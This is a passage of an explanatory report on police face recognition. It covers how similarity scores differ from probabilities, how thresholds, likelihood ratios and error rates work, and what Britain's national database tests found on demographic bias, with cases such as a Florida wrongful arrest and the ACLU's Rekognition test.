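# Confidence Scores and Error Rates in Police Recognition Systems: Whether Vendors Should Publish Them and How Police Use Them

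## What recognition systems report to police, and what publishing confidence could mean

Police recognition systems are software products that compare images or audio with stored records or known patterns, then propose an identity or raise an alert. Face recognition software searches a database of known faces for those that look most like a picture of an unknown person. Licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and weapon detectors work similarly with other inputs.

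Many face recognition systems give each result a similarity score, which measures how alike two images are by the software's own method of comparison. Vendors and police often call this a confidence score, which wrongly suggests that it is the probability that the match is correct. Calls for vendors to publish "confidence levels" could mean at least four different things, depending on where the number comes from and who gets to see it.

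The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida set up the first American police face recognition system in 2001. Garvie (2023), a researcher on police face recognition, conservatively estimates in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* that more than a quarter of the country's 15,000 police departments had access to a face database by 2016. In Britain, all 43 forces in England and Wales share the Police National Database, which has offered a face search since 2013. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's algorithm.

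### A face search, step by step

Retrospective facial recognition searches stored photographs after an event for matches to a probe image, the picture of the person police want to identify. The probe image may come from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The choices officers make about this image affect every score the system later produces. A blurred or shadowed face gives the software less facial detail to compare, and the United States has no universal minimum standard for probe images. Many systems also let the user edit the image before searching. Garvie lists cases in which officers pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, or replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from an internet search. The algorithm cannot distinguish the added parts from the original.

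The software next finds the face and converts it into a template, a digital code that represents its features. It then compares that template with the template of every image in a reference database of custody or driving licence photographs, and computes a similarity score for each pair. The British database holds about 19 million custody images. Florida's shared system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU's) lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after a face search. One search of a database that size therefore produces millions of scores, and people look at almost none of them.

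Each vendor sets its own scale for scores when it builds the algorithm, so a 0.8 from one product may mean something quite different from a 0.8 from another. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind the Police National Database and notes in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable.

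Two settings then cut the millions of scores down to a list that a person can read. One is the threshold, the lowest score at which the system returns a candidate. The other is the maximum length of the list. Vendors let customers combine them in different ways. *How Forensic Face Recognition Works* (2019), by the American vendor ROC, describes some configurations that present only images above a certain score and others that present the top 20, 50 or 100 whatever their scores. A system with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the person in the probe image is not in the database.

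The agency that runs a recognition system generally controls these settings. FedID's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a guide for policymakers by specialists from American government and industry, explains that the algorithm produces the score and the system administrator sets the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported in December 2025 that Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council had raised the threshold on the Police National Database after tests showed more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent, although the software had not changed. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month after making it.

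The buyer also decides which version of the software to run. The British database was still using version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, released in 2020, even though Cognitec had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The agency that hosts a system may also differ from the one that uses it. In Florida, Idemia supplies the algorithms for FACES, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office operates the system, and other agencies search it, including the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A duty on vendors alone would not cover the settings that the host and the searching agencies control.

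The system returns a list of candidates, which can be long and is usually in order of similarity. In 2019 the New York Police Department's system returned 200 or more possible matches per search, according to an expert's affidavit on the website of the NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. The expert also cites police documents in which the person police eventually charged had ranked 319th for similarity. The agency's presets determine whether the operator sees a score beside each face.

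A human operator then compares the probe image with the candidates and picks one or none. In Britain, a trained operator does this first and passes any match to the investigating officer, who checks it again. The Home Office treats the result as intelligence and requires other lines of enquiry before police act on it. Many American agencies have a similar rule on paper. The Michigan State Police, for instance, warn in capitals at the top of their reports that the document is an investigative lead and "not a positive identification".

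After a search, the investigator sees only what the operator reports, the judge sees only what the investigator writes in a warrant application, and the defence sees only what prosecutors disclose or a court orders them to hand over. Dillon's case shows how much information can be left out. In December 2023 a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search for an officer in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach. The officer's notes record "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not tell the officer how many candidates the search had returned or what the others had scored, and that the officer did not ask. The officer put the same sentence into the warrant application, which referred only to "a facial recognition program" and did not name the product or its maker, explain the score's scale or give the other candidates' scores. A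 judge signed the warrant, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Defendants often get less information than that. Garvie writes that warrant applications frequently leave out the face search, so a defence lawyer may have to guess that one took place.

### Live recognition

In live facial recognition, police first draw up a watchlist of people they are looking for, then point cameras at a street, and the software compares each passing face with the list. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, defines an alert as the notification that follows when a comparison scores above the threshold. An operator and an engagement officer, who stands near the cameras and may approach the person, then judge whether the two pictures show the same face. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition,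 according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament.

The threshold matters more here than in a retrospective search, where an operator can spend an hour reviewing a list of fifty faces and reject them all. On the street, a score above the threshold triggers an alert, and a wrong alert can lead officers to detain a passer-by within minutes. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner in London, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly matched him, as Wilding and Boffey reported. Forces can adjust this threshold too. The College describes it as "configurable" and tells forces to balance true alerts against an acceptable rate of false ones. Its definitions do not specify whether the officer who receives an alert should also see the score.

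### Percentages, stars and no number at all

The score operators see when they make a decision can look very different from one system to another. The affidavit on the NACDL website gives two examples of on-screen scores, "Match 96.03%" and "535.000", the second out of an unknown total. Other systems use decimals.

Some systems have rated matches with stars. In 2015 a crime analyst in Jacksonville searched FACES with a photograph of a man who had sold drugs to undercover officers. The system returned five people. Willie Lynch had one star and the other four had none, and the analyst testified that she did not know how many stars were possible, as Criminal Legal News reported. She also said that the first photograph in the results was not necessarily the best match, according to the digital rights group EFF. The law review article *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* reports that she had nevertheless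 sent the officers only the first result. Lynch later asked for the other four matches, and the court refused.

Systems can also report confidence in words. When British officers search the immigration database of faces, the system labels potential matches "High, Medium and Low". Guidance from the Home Office (2026) describes the label as an indicator and "not definitive", and requires a second officer to confirm any match.

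Some products have shown police no score at all. Clearview AI, an American company that searches billions of pictures from the public web, told police customers that its results came "ordered by similarity", with links to their sources. In a letter to a congressional committee about an early version of the app, the company's lawyers at Tor Ekeland Law wrote that users saw only the photographs and their links. To rank the faces, the software must have computed some kind of score that it didn't display.

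The percentage is probably the riskiest of these forms. An officer who reads "535.000" has at least some reason to ask what it is out of, but "96.03%" looks complete, and its two decimal places suggest a precision unrelated to how often such matches are right.

### Four meanings of "publishing confidence levels"

Publishing confidence levels could mean that vendors provide a score with each result. The officer in Jacksonville Beach received such a score. It shows how a candidate compares with others in the same search, provided that the reader sees the others too.

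A different demand is to publish the threshold in use, as London's Metropolitan Police does for live recognition. For a deployment in Ilford on 6 January 2026, the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a minimum threshold setting of 0.64, a watchlist of 16,843 people, an estimated 18,285 faces seen and 12 alerts, all of them true. The threshold alone would mean little to an outsider, but with the alert counts it lets people follow what happens when the force changes the setting.

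Others want error rates from tests, which show how often the system finds a person who is in the database and how often it returns someone when the person is not. The National Physical Laboratory's report on the Cognitec algorithm gives both rates at five thresholds. The American standards agency NIST has published curves of similar rates for an algorithm from Clearview, even though Clearview's app showed its users no score. Such figures may cover the algorithm alone, a staged search with human reviewers, or an agency's real searches. *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a Policing Project brief for American legislators, argues that only tests of real use show how well a particular agency's system performs.

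The most ambitious reading of "publishing confidence" is giving each result a calibrated probability, one that matches how often such results are right. Of the candidates reported at 40 per cent, 40 in every 100 would be the right person. Somebody would have to check these probabilities against known outcomes, using pictures like those police search with, because a similarity score written as a percentage does not show how often a match is right. The forensic review *Automated face recognition in forensic science* finds that automatic matching scores still lack the standard methods and empirical validation needed to make them reliable in court.

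Each of these needs its own argument, because different people hold the information and the risks differ. Vendors and laboratories hold test results, the agency knows its threshold, and the score appears on an operator's screen. A calibrated probability may not exist until someone calculates it. A score beside a face may sway the officer who is about to judge that face, whereas a table of error rates on a government website is too far removed from that judgment to sway the officer or help much.

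Publishing error rates without the threshold police use can also leave the public unable to tell which rates apply. The Home Office states that at the "operational setting" the Police National Database returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches, if that person is in the database. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council have refused to say what the setting is. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the algorithm exceeded 99 per cent at thresholds of both 0.75 and 0.70. But when the person was not in the test database, it still returned somebody in 13.1 per cent of searches at 0.75 and in 32.6 per cent at 0.70.

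## Why a 93 per cent match is not a 93 per cent probability

The "93% match" in the Dillon warrant application was a similarity score. To convert it into the probability that police had the right man, an officer would have needed information the software lacked, such as how many other people could have been the person in the picture.

### What the score measures

A face template is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network computes from a picture. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and think of it as an arrow. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person give arrows pointing nearly the same way, while pictures of different people give arrows that diverge. Many systems use the cosine of the angle θ between the arrows as the similarity score. For templates a and b,

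cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0 and opposite arrows score −1. Other systems measure the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows, so a lower number means a closer resemblance.

Since each vendor chooses its own scale, the same pair of pictures can get very different scores. Suppose the two have a cosine of 0.6. A vendor who stretches the range from −1 to 1 over a scale from 0 to 100 would show the pair as an 80 per cent match. Another could bend the scale so that the pair scored 93. The candidates would stay in the same order, and no match would become more reliable.

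Real products vary about as much. Amazon's face comparison service scores similarity from 0 ("very little similarity") to 100, according to *Rekognition face matching* by AWS, the company's cloud computing division. The vendor SAFR measures difference instead, with a default recognition threshold of 0.54. Its software also shows a probability beside close matches, but hides it once a match reaches "100% confidence".

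Scores from two products are not comparable even if both use the same scale. Each network learned from different training pictures and represents faces differently, so unrelated people might typically score 0.1 in one product and 0.3 in another. The same is true of two versions of one product if the vendor retrained the network in between. AWS warns customers that changes to its service may alter the outputs, and suggests that they retest periodically. An agency that keeps its old threshold with a new version may therefore be applying a stricter or looser standard without knowing it.

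### Calibration and how to test it

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often results given that probability are right. To test this, a laboratory collects many results for which it knows the truth, groups them by the probability the system gave, and counts how many in each group were right.

A system can rank faces well even if its scores are not accurate probabilities. Suppose its "90 per cent" results are correct 60 times in 100 and its "80 per cent" results 40 times in 100. The higher score still indicates the more likely match, but both scores overstate the chance that a match is correct.

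A system that passes the test on one mix of cases may not pass it on another. Suppose a laboratory calibrates a system on searches in which the right person is in the database half the time. If a police force then uses it on searches in which the right person is there only one time in ten, the probabilities it reports will be too high.

Forensic scientists avoid this problem by reporting a likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the mix of cases. Geradts (2026) explains in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* that a ratio of 1,000 should mean that pictures of one person would produce the observed score 1,000 times as often as pictures of two different people. It does not mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the two pictures show the same person, because those odds also depend on how likely that was before the comparison.

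### Prior odds

The starting point is the prior odds, meaning the odds that the candidate is the person in the picture before anyone takes the score into account. Bayes' rule then gives the odds afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1,000 and police know that the person in the picture is one of ten employees with a key to a storeroom. If no other evidence distinguishes the ten, the prior odds for each are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 9, or a probability of about 99 per cent.

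If the picture instead comes from a street camera and could show any of 10,000 people, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 9,999, and the probability is about 9 per cent. The software, the two pictures and the score could be the same as in the storeroom case, but more innocent people had a chance to resemble the culprit. Each of them is 1,000 times less likely than the culprit to produce that score, but there are 9,999 of them, so the score is about ten times as likely to come from one of them as from the culprit.

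The calculation also works backwards, to show how strong the evidence must be before "93 per cent" is true.

| People who could equally well be in the picture | Prior odds | Probability with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 | Likelihood ratio needed for 93 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 99.1 per cent | about 120 |
| 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 9.1 per cent | about 133,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.1 per cent | about 13 million |

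Large police databases such as Florida's FACES are at the bottom of this table or below it, even if many people appear in them more than once. Investigators usually know something about the culprit that the score doesn't include, such as an approximate age or the town where the crime happened, and this shrinks the pool. Evidence they find later, such as a phone record placing the candidate at the scene, raises the odds again but isn't in the score either.

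### Why a vendor cannot print one valid probability

A vendor writing software for hundreds of agencies cannot know whether the next search will resemble the storeroom case or the street case. The vendor could let the officer enter the prior odds, but the printed probability would then partly reflect the officer's own suspicion while looking like the software's independent result.

The vendor also cannot know whether the culprit is in the database. If there is only an even chance that the 10,000 people in the earlier example include the culprit, the prior odds for each candidate fall to 1 to 19,999, and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 now gives a probability of just under 5 per cent. If officers later learn that the culprit was never in the database, the probability for every candidate is zero, however high the scores.

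The same score can also carry different weight with a sharp portrait than with a blurred video frame. AWS gives the example of two applications that compare live selfies with passport-style photographs. One uses a smartphone held at arm's length and the other a camera in a doorway, and AWS expects their error rates to differ even if both customers set everything up perfectly. Software can measure picture quality and allow for it, at least in part. When Geradts added the quality of both images to the calculation for one recogniser, its likelihood ratios for video improved considerably.

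A search of a large collection also tends to find look-alikes, because it picks the closest faces from everyone there. AWS advises more care with larger collections for this reason. Geradts tested pairs of computer-generated people who closely resembled each other, and 7 to 9 per cent of the pairs received a likelihood ratio above 100 in favour of being the same person.

### Likelihood ratios from face scores

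Researchers have nevertheless found ways to convert similarity scores into something with a stable meaning. In the usual method, a laboratory collects mated pairs (two pictures of one person) and non-mated pairs (pictures of two people), and runs them all through the recogniser. It then fits a curve by logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, which amounts to choosing two numbers α and β in

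log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

β stretches or shrinks the vendor's scale and α shifts it, so the output no longer depends on the units the vendor chose. Forensic scientists use the same method for voices and written texts. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), which applies it to authorship, warns that without good calibration a likelihood ratio "loses its meaning as the weight of evidence".

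The laboratory then checks the result on people whose pictures it did not use for the fitting. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs]

The formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 adds a penalty of only 0.001 if the pair is mated, but about 10 if it is not. A useless system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 has a Cllr of exactly 1, and a perfect system approaches 0. Cllr reflects both how well the system separates mated from non-mated pairs and how well calibrated its likelihood ratios are. Researchers therefore often compare it with the lowest Cllr achievable by recalibrating the same scores. The difference measures the effect of poor calibration.

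The relevance of a good Cllr depends on the pictures used to calculate it. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) recommends validation data that match the conditions of the case as closely as possible. Such data are hard to find for faces, because few collections contain many people of known identity from every ethnic group, filmed by poor cameras.

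Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tried to fill the gap with synthetic faces. Image generators produced 4,991 imaginary people from 18 ancestry groups, each shown in passport photographs, everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video. Eight recognisers then compared 689,484 pairs. Seven were open source, and the eighth, called System C in the study, was a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. System C's Cllr was 0.127 on CCTV stills and 0.347 on video, so its likelihood ratios were informative on both but much less so on video.

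More troublingly, when Geradts fitted one curve for everybody, as a laboratory normally would, the likelihood ratios came out too high for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European ones. Averaged over seven of the systems, the gap between the extremes was more than fivefold, but it was not visible in the overall Cllr. Relative to the average group, a reported ratio of 1,000 would correspond to about 470 for an Indonesian face and about 2,600 for a northern European one. In the street example with 10,000 people, those ratios give probabilities of 4 or 5 per cent and about 20 per cent.

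Synthetic faces might exaggerate the problem, since the generators made people in some groups look too much alike. Geradts therefore repeated the test on two collections of real photographs from the web. In one, the gap between groups was at least as large as with synthetic faces, roughly 6-fold to 15-fold depending on the recogniser. In the other, which had cleaner images, it was about twofold. In both collections, the likelihood ratios for white faces were too low. The direction of the bias therefore seems reliable, but its size in any real case remains uncertain.

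Geradts advises against fitting a separate curve for each group, because the laboratory would have to know the suspect's ancestry and use it in calculating the evidence, and because the overall Cllr did not improve in these tests. An alternative is to compare the probe with several hundred unrelated faces as well, and to judge the score against those. This narrowed the gaps but did not close them. One version, with a curve fitted only on synthetic CCTV stills, also did well on real surveillance pictures of 130 people, with a Cllr of 0.020 compared with 0.018 for a curve fitted on those pictures. But another version gave 4 to 7 per cent of the non-mated pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, so a laboratory would need to validate the exact procedure it planned to use.

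Some forensic scientists object to basing likelihood ratios on similarity scores. A score measures how similar two faces are but not how unusual they are. Two pictures that share a rare combination of features are stronger evidence than two that share an ordinary one, even when both pairs are equally similar. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) argues that score-based ratios leave out this element, which forensic scientists call typicality, and so do not meet the strict definition of a likelihood ratio. Feature-based methods model the measurements themselves. For faces, *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* takes a step in that direction. It merges the templates from several poor pictures of the same unknown person and feeds the result into a statistical model that takes typicality into account.

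The objection is sound in principle, but a score-based ratio is still better than a bare percentage because a laboratory can check it. Its weakness for police searches is more practical, in that a laboratory cannot credibly report a ratio far beyond what its test data support. Geradts therefore capped the ratios. The largest collection the study used to calculate them had 1.9 million non-mated pairs, but a search among a million people would need a ratio of about 13 million to justify "93 per cent". For now, these methods are better suited to comparing one suspect with one picture than to putting a number beside every face on a candidate list.

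### Evidence that high scores do mean something

Officers still have reason to consider scores. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, compared human witnesses with FaceNet, an open-source recogniser from Google, and found that FaceNet's strongest scores were associated with correct identifications.

The researchers used six videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings. Two of the perpetrators were Black, two Hispanic and two white, and each group had one fairly clear video and one less clear one. After each video, the 237 participants spent about 75 seconds on an unrelated task and then looked at a line-up of six photographs. The line-up contained either the perpetrator or a similar-looking innocent person, the "innocent suspect". The other photographs showed fillers, people known to have nothing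 to do with the crime. Participants picked someone or answered that the perpetrator was not there, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

FaceNet compared faces from the same videos with the same photographs. It was better than the participants at telling guilty from innocent suspects, on both clear and unclear videos. On the unclear videos, it picked the guilty suspect 39 per cent of the time and the innocent one 15 per cent, while the participants picked the guilty suspect 24 per cent of the time and the innocent one 28 per cent. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the software, because people had to rely on memory while FaceNet compared the two images directly.

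They then sorted FaceNet's choices into six bands by distance, with smaller distances meaning closer matches. In the closest band, below 1.1, every suspect it chose was guilty, and accuracy was generally lower at larger distances. Human confidence was also informative. Of the participants who chose a suspect with more than 90 per cent confidence, 46 chose the guilty one and 6 the innocent one.

The perfect result comes from many frames of only six videos, and frames of the same face on the same camera are hardly independent tests. The accuracy figure also counts only choices of a suspect, guilty or innocent, and not choices of a filler. That matters because in most of the videos FaceNet found the fillers closer to the perpetrator than the innocent suspect was, although people had judged the innocent suspect most similar.

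The researchers also ran a simpler test, closer to police practice, with a single probe image from each video. The guilty person's photograph was the closest match in five of the six videos, and a filler's was the closest in the sixth. In the clear video with a Black perpetrator, one filler had a distance of 1.04, which was inside the "perfect" band and closer than the 1.07 for the guilty person in one of the other videos. FaceNet still ranked the perpetrator first in that line-up because his photograph was even closer. If his photograph had been missing, the filler would have ranked first with a score in the most reliable band.

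Results from a line-up of six also may not hold for a database of millions. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues suggest that Clearview's collection may come to include nearly everyone, so that the culprit is always in it. That would settle whether the culprit is in the database, but the database would also contain nearly all the culprit's look-alikes. They tested only one recogniser, and they ask for replications on other systems, including the ones police use, before anyone turns the finding into advice. Their suggestion that officers may benefit from considering similarity values along with other evidence seems right, because within one system, and with pictures of similar quality, a higher score is better evidence than a lower one.

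### Amazon, the ACLU and the 80 per cent setting

The best-known public argument about these numbers took place in 2018, over Amazon's Rekognition. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test in which the ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it with pictures of all 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The software matched 28 members, a little over 5 per cent, with other people's arrest photographs. The test cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*.

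Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* reported that a spokesperson called the default of 80 per cent acceptable for pictures of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but said Amazon advised customers to use at least 95 per cent for police work. Matt Wood, who ran the company's machine learning business, then wrote in a blog post that the threshold should be 99 per cent. He also reported that Amazon had repeated the test at 99 per cent on a set of faces 30 times larger and found no false matches.

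Both sides had a point. The ACLU had tested the service at Amazon's default threshold, which a police department would get if it changed nothing. But Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's face recognition tests, said in the Route Fifty article that nobody would claim the threshold suited the purpose. Amazon's rerun also fits the FaceNet result, because a stricter threshold removed the errors. The rerun did not show how many correct matches police would lose at 99 per cent, and Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, warned that false negatives rise at such settings.

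The ACLU's numbers also show why prior odds matter. Comparing 535 faces with 25,000 photographs takes more than 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members counts as one false match, only about one in 480,000 non-mated pairs scored at least 80 per cent. If genuine pairs nearly always score that high, the likelihood ratio for such a score would be in the hundreds of thousands. Yet all 28 matches were wrong. Presumably none of the members had an arrest photograph in the database, so the prior odds were zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

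Amazon's advice on thresholds kept changing. POGO's *About-Face*, a timeline by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight, begins before the test, with an Amazon blog post that used an 85 per cent threshold in an example of police work. Early in 2019 reporters at Gizmodo found that a police client in Washington County, Oregon, applied no minimum score. Its system, which Amazon had helped to design, returned the five closest faces however low they scored. An Amazon executive defended the arrangement on the grounds that people reviewed every lead. ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition* reported that the company soon afterwards published policy guidelines that again called for a 99 per cent threshold and human review.

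A low threshold can be reasonable in some cases. Grother gave the example of the man arrested for the 2018 shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, who would not give his name. Grother said investigators in that position can set the threshold near zero because they have time to study the candidates. Amazon's position was a problem because its public statements differed from what it helped a customer to do.

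In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police use of the face comparison feature for a year. It extended the halt "until further notice" in 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The moratorium is still in the company's 2026 service terms and covers police departments' criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported that a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK law enforcement despite the moratorium, which the company denies.

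Amazon still mixes up similarity and probability when it explains the score. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* says developers can measure "the likelihood that faces in two images are of the same person", then calls the output a similarity score in the next sentence. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes the score as a measure of how likely two faces are to be the same person, but adds that "even a 99% similarity does not guarantee" a match. The technical description of the service is more careful, and tells customers to collect pairs of pictures like their own, label each pair as a match or a non-match, and try different thresholds until they are satisfied with the results.

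The same "Facts" page recommends 99 per cent where accuracy matters and quotes Wood's view that government could reasonably specify the confidence levels police must meet. A law that did so would have to name a product and a version, since 99 on Amazon's scale has no fixed equivalent on another vendor's. Amazon's own AWS service terms set no minimum score for law enforcement agencies that use the feature in criminal investigations. They do require a trained person to examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match that could affect someone's civil liberties, and they require the agency to publish a description of how it uses face recognition.

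## Error rates, and how the threshold changes them

When a police force raises the threshold, the system returns fewer strangers but is more likely to leave out the right person, whose score may fall below it. Testers measure these two mistakes on different searches, since a system can only miss someone who is in the database.

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) comes from mated searches, those for a person who is in the reference database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) comes from non-mated searches, those for a person who is not:

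TPIR = mated searches that return the right person ÷ all mated searches

FPIR = non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all non-mated searches

Raising the threshold only removes candidates, so it can lower the rates of correct and false matches but cannot raise either. A police force that wants both more correct matches and fewer false ones needs better software or better pictures.

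The false positive identification rate (FPIR) counts searches that return at least one stranger, so a search that returns one stranger adds as much to it as a search that returns 150. It also excludes any strangers returned alongside the right person in a mated search, where the person being searched for is in the database.

### The test of Britain's national algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory measured both rates for the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database, in a report that the Home Office published in December 2025. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets under 18. All were photographed in custody style, with a smartphone and with an ordinary digital camera, and nearly all had also taken selfies.

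The test database held one custody-style picture of each volunteer and about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. The fillers showed about 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 images for each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches, in which the volunteer's picture was in the database. It ran another 3,914 searches after removing the volunteer's picture, so any candidate the system returned was someone else.

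With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two more. It could not process the picture in the remaining search. But the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 100 per cent, because every search for someone who is not in the database also returns candidates. A threshold can lower the FPIR, but it can also exclude correct matches.

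| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white subjects | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, the first step, finds the right person in another 5.5 of every 100 mated searches and returns a stranger in only 0.2 of every 100 non-mated searches. The last step, from 0.75 to 0.70, finds the right person in another 0.3 of every 100 mated searches and returns a stranger in almost 20 more of every 100 non-mated searches.

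False matches are still possible at a threshold of 0.90, although the test found none. At the usual 95% confidence level, a system that makes no errors in 3,914 independent trials could have a true error rate as high as about 1 in 1,300. The real limit is somewhat higher because the test reuses the same 401 faces, so its trials are not fully independent.

The volunteers also included a pair of identical twins. The software never misidentified one as the other while both were in the database, but their pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person usually do, so no threshold would reliably separate two people that similar. The laboratory left the twins' comparisons out of its FPIR figures.

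### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a stranger in 5.5 per cent of non-mated searches for Black subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent for white subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

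Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings, which fits the rates of 9.9 and 0.1 per cent at 0.80. It is beyond reasonable doubt that the rate is higher for Black women, but the exact ratio is uncertain. For white women, and for white subjects as a whole, the margin of error is as large as the rate itself. This suggests that all the false matches in these groups came from a single volunteer, in which case one more such volunteer could have halved the ratio.

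At a higher threshold, the differences between groups appear in misses instead of false matches. At a threshold of 0.90 nobody got a false match, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 97.9 per cent for Asian subjects, 91.3 per cent for white subjects and 86.9 per cent for Black subjects. The system missed about one Black man in six. A miss rarely harms the person in the picture, but the victim of the crime may consider it harmful.

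A false match in a retrospective search harms the person whose custody photograph appears on the candidate list. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the mix of people police search for affects who is wrongly listed. When the laboratory recalculated its results as if the probe images followed the ethnic and gender mix of arrests, white men's share of the false matches ranked first at a threshold of 0.70 rose from 4 to 29 per cent. The report concludes that the mix of probe images can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

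The same recalculation shows how much the bias matters. White men account for 69 per cent of those arrests, so they are heavily under-represented among the strangers. Black women account for 1 per cent of the arrests but 9 per cent of the strangers.

### From error rates to precision

Neither TPIR nor FPIR is the figure an officer with a candidate on the screen most needs, which is how often such candidates are right. That is the precision, and it also depends on how many searches are mated. If p is the mated share, then

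precision = p × TPIR / (p × TPIR + (1 − p) × FPIR)

The numerator is the share of all searches that return the right person, and the denominator is the share that return anyone. For simplicity, the formula treats each search as giving one top result and assumes that a mated search returns either the right person or nobody. The TPIRs for separate groups also count searches that return the right person in second place, but this makes almost no difference here.

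Suppose one search in five is mated and the threshold is 0.80. Of 1,000 searches for white people, 200 are mated, and at a TPIR of 98.7 per cent the system finds the right person in about 197 of them. The other 800 produce 0.3 false matches on average, so precision is 99.8 per cent.

For Black women the TPIR is slightly higher, at 99.4 per cent, so the system finds the right person in about 199 of the 200 mated searches. But it also returns a stranger in 9.9 per cent of the other 800 searches, or about 79 times, which lowers precision to 71.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a returned candidate, as described in the previous section, is about 2,500 for white subjects and 10 for Black women. An officer who had learned from searches for white suspects that the system was almost never wrong would be misled by more than one in four of the matches it returned for Black women.

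| Share of searches that are mated | White subjects at 0.80 | Black women at 0.80 | Black women at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 71.5% | 95.3% |
| 2% | 98.1% | 17.0% | 62.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers TPIR for Black women by only 1.4 points, and in the middle row it removes nearly 90% of the false matches.

Nobody can observe p directly, since police search for people they have not identified. A joint review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and Scotland's police inspectorate found that almost 98 per cent of Police Scotland's searches produced no match or lead. The mated share is probably higher than the remaining 2 per cent, because the software misses people in the database when pictures are poor, and operators may reject correct candidates. Even so, the Scottish figure suggests the last row of the table is not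 absurd.

### Why police searches differ from the test

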